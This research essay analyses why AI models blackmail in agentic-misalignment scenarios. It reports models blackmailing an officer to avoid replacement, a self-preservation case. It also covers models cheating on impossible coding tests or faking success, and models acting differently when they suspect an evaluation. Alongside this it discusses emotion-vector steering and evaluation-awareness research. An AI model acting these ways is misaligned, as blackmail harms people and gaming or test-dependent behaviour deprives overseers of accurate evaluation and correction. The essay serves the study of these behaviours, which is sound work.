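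Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers built the scenario to leave only two real options. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes them as saying that they had to keep adding details. In the scenario, nobody could reach the chief executive, other employees had already failed to change the officer's mind, and the deadline was close.

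Suppose an update doubles the rate of blackmail. Let p be the probability of replacement if the agent takes its best harmless option, such as a plea to the officer, and let q be the probability if it blackmails him. L is the weight it gives to avoiding replacement, and H is the weight it gives to not harming him. The agent also puts a probability r on the situation being real. If the situation is a test, blackmail gains it nothing and costs it T, perhaps because it fails the test. It should then blackmail him when

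r[(p − q)L − H] > (1 − r)T

At least five different changes could tip this comparison towards blackmail.

| What changed | Effect in the formula | What a tester could measure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is surer that replacement is coming | p rises | The probability of replacement it reports if it does nothing |
| It gives more weight to avoiding replacement | L rises | Its choices when the prompt states the probability of replacement |
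| It sees fewer alternatives | p rises | The probability it reports that a plea would work |
| It is readier to do harm | H falls | Harmful acts in tasks where nobody threatens it |
| It is surer that the situation is real | r rises | The probability it reports that the emails are genuine |

The last row is easy to mistake for a change in the action threshold. Let q be 0.3, L 100, H 40 and T 50. An agent that is 80% sure the situation is real should blackmail once p passes about 83%. At 70% sure, p has to pass 91%. If the agent puts p at 90% throughout, this small loss of confidence stops the blackmail, and a tester who measured only p would conclude that the agent had become more reluctant to do harm. (All of this assumes that the agent weighs consequences. A model might also blackmail the officer because the emails read like the start of a thriller.)

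### Vectors for 171 emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations in this scenario. They began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then took each emotion's average and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get that emotion's vector.

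Some of what remained had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce it, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions of variation (enough to account for half the variance) and removed them from every vector. They took most readings about two-thirds of the way through the network.

In one test, a user writes that they took Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain, and only the dose varies. The researchers read the model's activations just before the reply. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the reading for "afraid" rose and the one for "calm" fell. In another version, the user feels great and wants more. Early layers showed no systematic difference between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, but in later layers the reading for "terrified" was higher at the larger dose, even though the user sounded cheerful. The reading therefore reflects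 an assessment of the situation rather than simply copying the user's mood.

A larger dose makes harm both more likely and more severe, so a fear reading that rises with the dose could reflect either, even though it looks like a threat belief. A tester could separate likelihood from severity with prompts that state both, for instance one with a 10% chance of a headache and another with a 10% chance of death.

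The vectors also affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and scored each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. They then steered the model with one emotion vector at a time while it read half of the activities, leaving the other half unsteered as a control. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If the model liked two activities equally, raising one by 212 points would make the model choose it about 77% of the time.

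Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, doubt that these are emotions in any functional sense, and think the vectors may only represent the meanings of emotion words. In their account of human emotion, emotions affect both how a person interprets a situation, through a process called appraisal, and how readily the person acts. If a model learned about desperation from human writing, a vector for desperation could easily change both the model's beliefs and its threshold for acting, which would make it hard to use the vector to separate the two.

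### Steering towards desperation

Without steering, the model blackmailed the officer in 22% of runs across similar scenarios. Goldenberg and Gross report that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers steered towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to 0% when they steered the opposite way. Anthropic's own summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes the two vectors separately, with "desperate" raising the rate and "calm" lowering it. The model was an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

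The "desperate" reading also changed without steering. It rose as the model read the officer's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet, because the vectors also track other characters' emotions. It spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

In a second set of tests, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements, such as a time limit that no honest solution could satisfy. Steering towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model filled its reasoning with capital letters and outbursts. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed composed. In those cases, a tester who read only the text would have found no sign of the cause.

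The emails were the same with and without steering, so they can't explain the change from 22% to 72%. The results rule out few other causes. The coding tasks contain no threat of replacement, so a vector that changed only the belief in replacement wouldn't have increased cheating there. Both results would make sense if steering made the model see fewer alternatives, since a desperate agent may see no honest way to finish the code or keep its job. They would also make sense if steering made the model care more about avoiding failure or more willing to do harm.

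Subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail. If that vector represented belief in a threat, subtracting it should have made the agent less worried about replacement and less inclined to blackmail. The increase fits better with a lower reluctance to do harm or less concern about getting caught. Adding a moderate amount of "angry" also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A stronger belief that it will be replaced gives an agent no reason to do that.

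To choose between the remaining causes, researchers would need to measure how the model appraises its situation during steering. They could copy the steered conversation just before the decision and ask the model how likely it is to be replaced, whether a plea might work and whether the emails are genuine. Anthropic's summary reports blackmail rates and the style of the replies under steering, but not these estimates. It also does not compare the blackmail rates with those under random vectors of the same length, which is one of the checks needed to support a causal claim about a vector. The contrasting effects of different emotions partly make up for the missing comparison, since a general disturbance would be unlikely to raise blackmail with one vector and reduce it to zero with another while the model kept writing sensibly.

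### Two small independent studies

An independent researcher ran the blackmail scenario on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and the model blackmailed the executive in about two-thirds of runs. The prompt was the same in every run, so any differences between runs had to come from random sampling of the model's words.

The researcher trained probes on 83 runs that ended in blackmail and a matched set that didn't. When the model first noticed its leverage, no probe could reliably predict what it would do. By the end of the model's reasoning, the best probe ranked a blackmail run above a restrained run about 74% of the time.

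Steering against the direction that predicted blackmail reduced it only as much as steering equally hard in a random direction. The steering may have been applied at the wrong layer, so the researcher tried three, having specified in advance that the earlier ones would be the real test. The blackmail rate fell from 67% to between 53% and 60%, a drop that could be due to chance in samples this small. Removing the direction from every layer cut blackmail to zero, but all 15 replies were gibberish.

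The researcher then built a second direction from 20 pairs of sentences that described the same situation in a desperate and a calm tone.

| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, double strength | 0% | 0% |

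With 15 to 20 runs per row, the rise from 67% to 80% could easily be chance, but the fall to 13% probably isn't. The comparison at double strength is also informative, because a push towards calm left most replies readable and random pushes of the same size left none. The experiment had no random comparison at single strength, where the effect is cleanest.

The desperate direction and the one that predicted blackmail have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, yet only the first controlled the behaviour. They are less alike than that sounds, since the part of one that lies at right angles to the other is still 66% as long as the whole vector. The emotional part may be what matters. But the two experiments also used different layers and different amounts of steering, and the researcher couldn't rule out that this made the difference. (In a third informal test, a model that blackmailed in 86 of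 100 runs did so in 82 after steering towards calm and 89 after steering towards desperation. Both changes are within chance.)

The other study used Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. In the prompt's scenario, the model has failed a coding test seven times, faces shutdown if it fails again, and has a way to cheat. The researcher added or subtracted a vector for being calm and confident, and ran each condition 50 times.

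| Way to cheat | No steering | Vector subtracted | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting to fake a pass | 26% | 4% | 44% |
| Copy a stored answer | 46% | 0% | 8% |
| Report a false success to a web service | 56% | – | 43% |

In the first row, steering with the vector one way raises cheating and steering the other way lowers it, whereas in the second row any steering reduces cheating. The first row seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that calm reduces cheating, but the vector for calm alone left the rate at 22%, so the rise to 44% may come from the confidence.

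A vector for authorisation, built from stories about agents that did or didn't have permission to act, worked more consistently. In seven of nine conditions, the cheating rate was 14 to 52 percentage points higher with the vector added than with it subtracted. In one of them, the rate was 65% without steering, 20% with the vector subtracted and 72% with it added. If the vector represents a belief that the shortcut is allowed, steering with it changes that belief, not the threat belief. An agent that thinks it has permission sees less wrong with cheating, so H falls, which lowers the agent's action threshold.

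Probes separated cheating from honest replies within a condition but did little better than chance on conditions they weren't trained on. Suppressing the probes' directions did not consistently reduce cheating, so, as in the first study, a direction that predicted cheating did not help prevent it. A language model judged which replies were cheating, and a second one agreed with it only moderately. Both studies add to the evidence that such vectors affect drastic actions, but they don't show which of the five causes is responsible because neither asked the steered model about the danger or its options.

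### The belief that a situation is a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it represents or states that its situation is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures this by counting the runs in which a model mentions unprompted that it might be in a test, and by asking the model to tell test transcripts from real ones. The study notes that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because developers don't yet deploy models in many of the high-stakes situations that these tests imitate.

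In the account that thezvi quotes, the researchers asked Claude whether it thought the blackmail scenario was real. Claude blackmailed the officer in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the scenario was an evaluation.

Suppose these two rates stay the same, but an update makes the model better at spotting tests, so that it judges the scenario real in 20% of runs instead of 80%. The overall blackmail rate falls from 45% to 16%, even though the new version is just as willing to blackmail someone when it believes the situation is real. Its estimate of the threat within that situation may also be unchanged.

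The gap between 55% and 6.5% may overstate the effect of the belief, because the model reached its own conclusion about whether the scenario was a test. A model already inclined to hold back may also be more inclined to call the scenario a test. Experiments that manipulate the belief avoid this problem. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note made models mention testing more often and greatly reduced the bias, but like a safety prompt, it may also have made them more careful.

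The wording of such notes matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a special marker when it treats its situation as a test. Adding a note that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero. A note that the model was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. Changing the prompt worked better than steering with a vector.

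Belief in a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one case in which steering a model away from test awareness made it carry out a harmful task it had refused, and another in which steering towards awareness did the same, because a hypothetical request seems harmless. The bank could see either effect when it replays last month's accounts. If its agent notices the old dates, the agent may lock more accounts because no customer will suffer, or fewer because it expects the bank to penalise wrongful locks.

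*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues against relying on a single rate of awareness, because different ways of thinking about a test are associated with different behaviour.

### Suppressing the suspicion

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic also tried to remove the suspicion from inside the model. The model's representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training, and they were active on the blackmail emails. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model mentioned testing much less and in some cases misbehaved more. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that stated awareness fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

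In later models the effect was similar or smaller. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (the developer's published safety report), quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions and had limited effects elsewhere. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes the same pattern in Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing significantly more than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

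The natural interpretation is that the models had behaved well partly because they suspected a test. The Opus 4.6 card offers another interpretation: wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder about tests in real use. A representation of "suspicious content" should respond to a criminal's lies as well as to a tester's inventions. If the bank suppressed it in its own agent, the agent might trust thieves more, so the bank would have lowered the threat belief along with the belief in a test.

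The steering may also act on refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested this with individual neurons, the single numbers that a layer computes on the way to its output. They found the neurons whose values differed most between sentences of reasoning that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning, then fixed those neurons at their average value over the rest of the reasoning. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced the share of runs that mentioned testing from between 13% and 52%, depending on the model and the benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Fixing random neurons had little effect.

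Refusals of harmful requests also fell. In the open reasoning model QwQ-32B, they fell even on questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention, so the loss of remarks about testing can't explain that drop. On those questions, holding 30,000 neurons lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random neurons lowered them to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention but restored whatever part of the change lay along the model's refusal direction. Mentions of testing stayed rare, and about half of the lost refusals came back. They divide the total drop in refusals as follows:

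| Route from the neurons to refusal | Share of the drop |
|---|---|
| The model no longer writes that it may be in a test | 4% to 10% |
| The neurons no longer add to the refusal direction | 48% to 57% |
| Unspoken suspicion of a test, and any other internal change | 39% to 47% |

The first share is uncertain enough that it could be zero, and the last is only an upper limit for unspoken suspicion. The division comes from one model and one benchmark, and a single direction may not capture everything that leads to refusal. The division still shows that an intervention aimed at a belief can change an action largely through something other than that belief. The rise in misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 could have a similar explanation.

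### Reading a change in the rate

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on the wider effects of evaluation awareness. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted text about testing into the reasoning of open models and found a limited effect on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks increased refusals in the open model Kimi K2.5, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test reduced covert misbehaviour. A model may also recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which the gap in compliance exceeded 1% for only five.

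Correcting for evaluation awareness is harder than measuring it, because discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test leaves those in which it silently suspects one. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary, reports that Mythos Preview's activations showed such a suspicion in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because, according to the system card, which Willison quotes, the model often said it was in a test and probably suspected one even when it didn't say so.

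Comparisons between different developers' models have the same problem. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that on a version of Anthropic's test, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. If Kimi blackmailed people less often than DeepSeek, the difference could come entirely from how often each model believed the emails.

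The same doubt applies to Anthropic's emotion vectors, because a desperate agent might be less inclined to wonder whether the emails are fake. Suppose the early Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed at the two rates from the earlier experiment, 55% when it believed the scenario was real and 6.5% when it didn't. Its 22% rate without steering would then mean that it believed the scenario in about a third of runs. Even if steering made it believe the scenario every time, the rate would rise only to 55%, but the rate with steering was 72%. If these rates held, a change in this belief could account for up to two-thirds of the increase, and the rest would need another cause.
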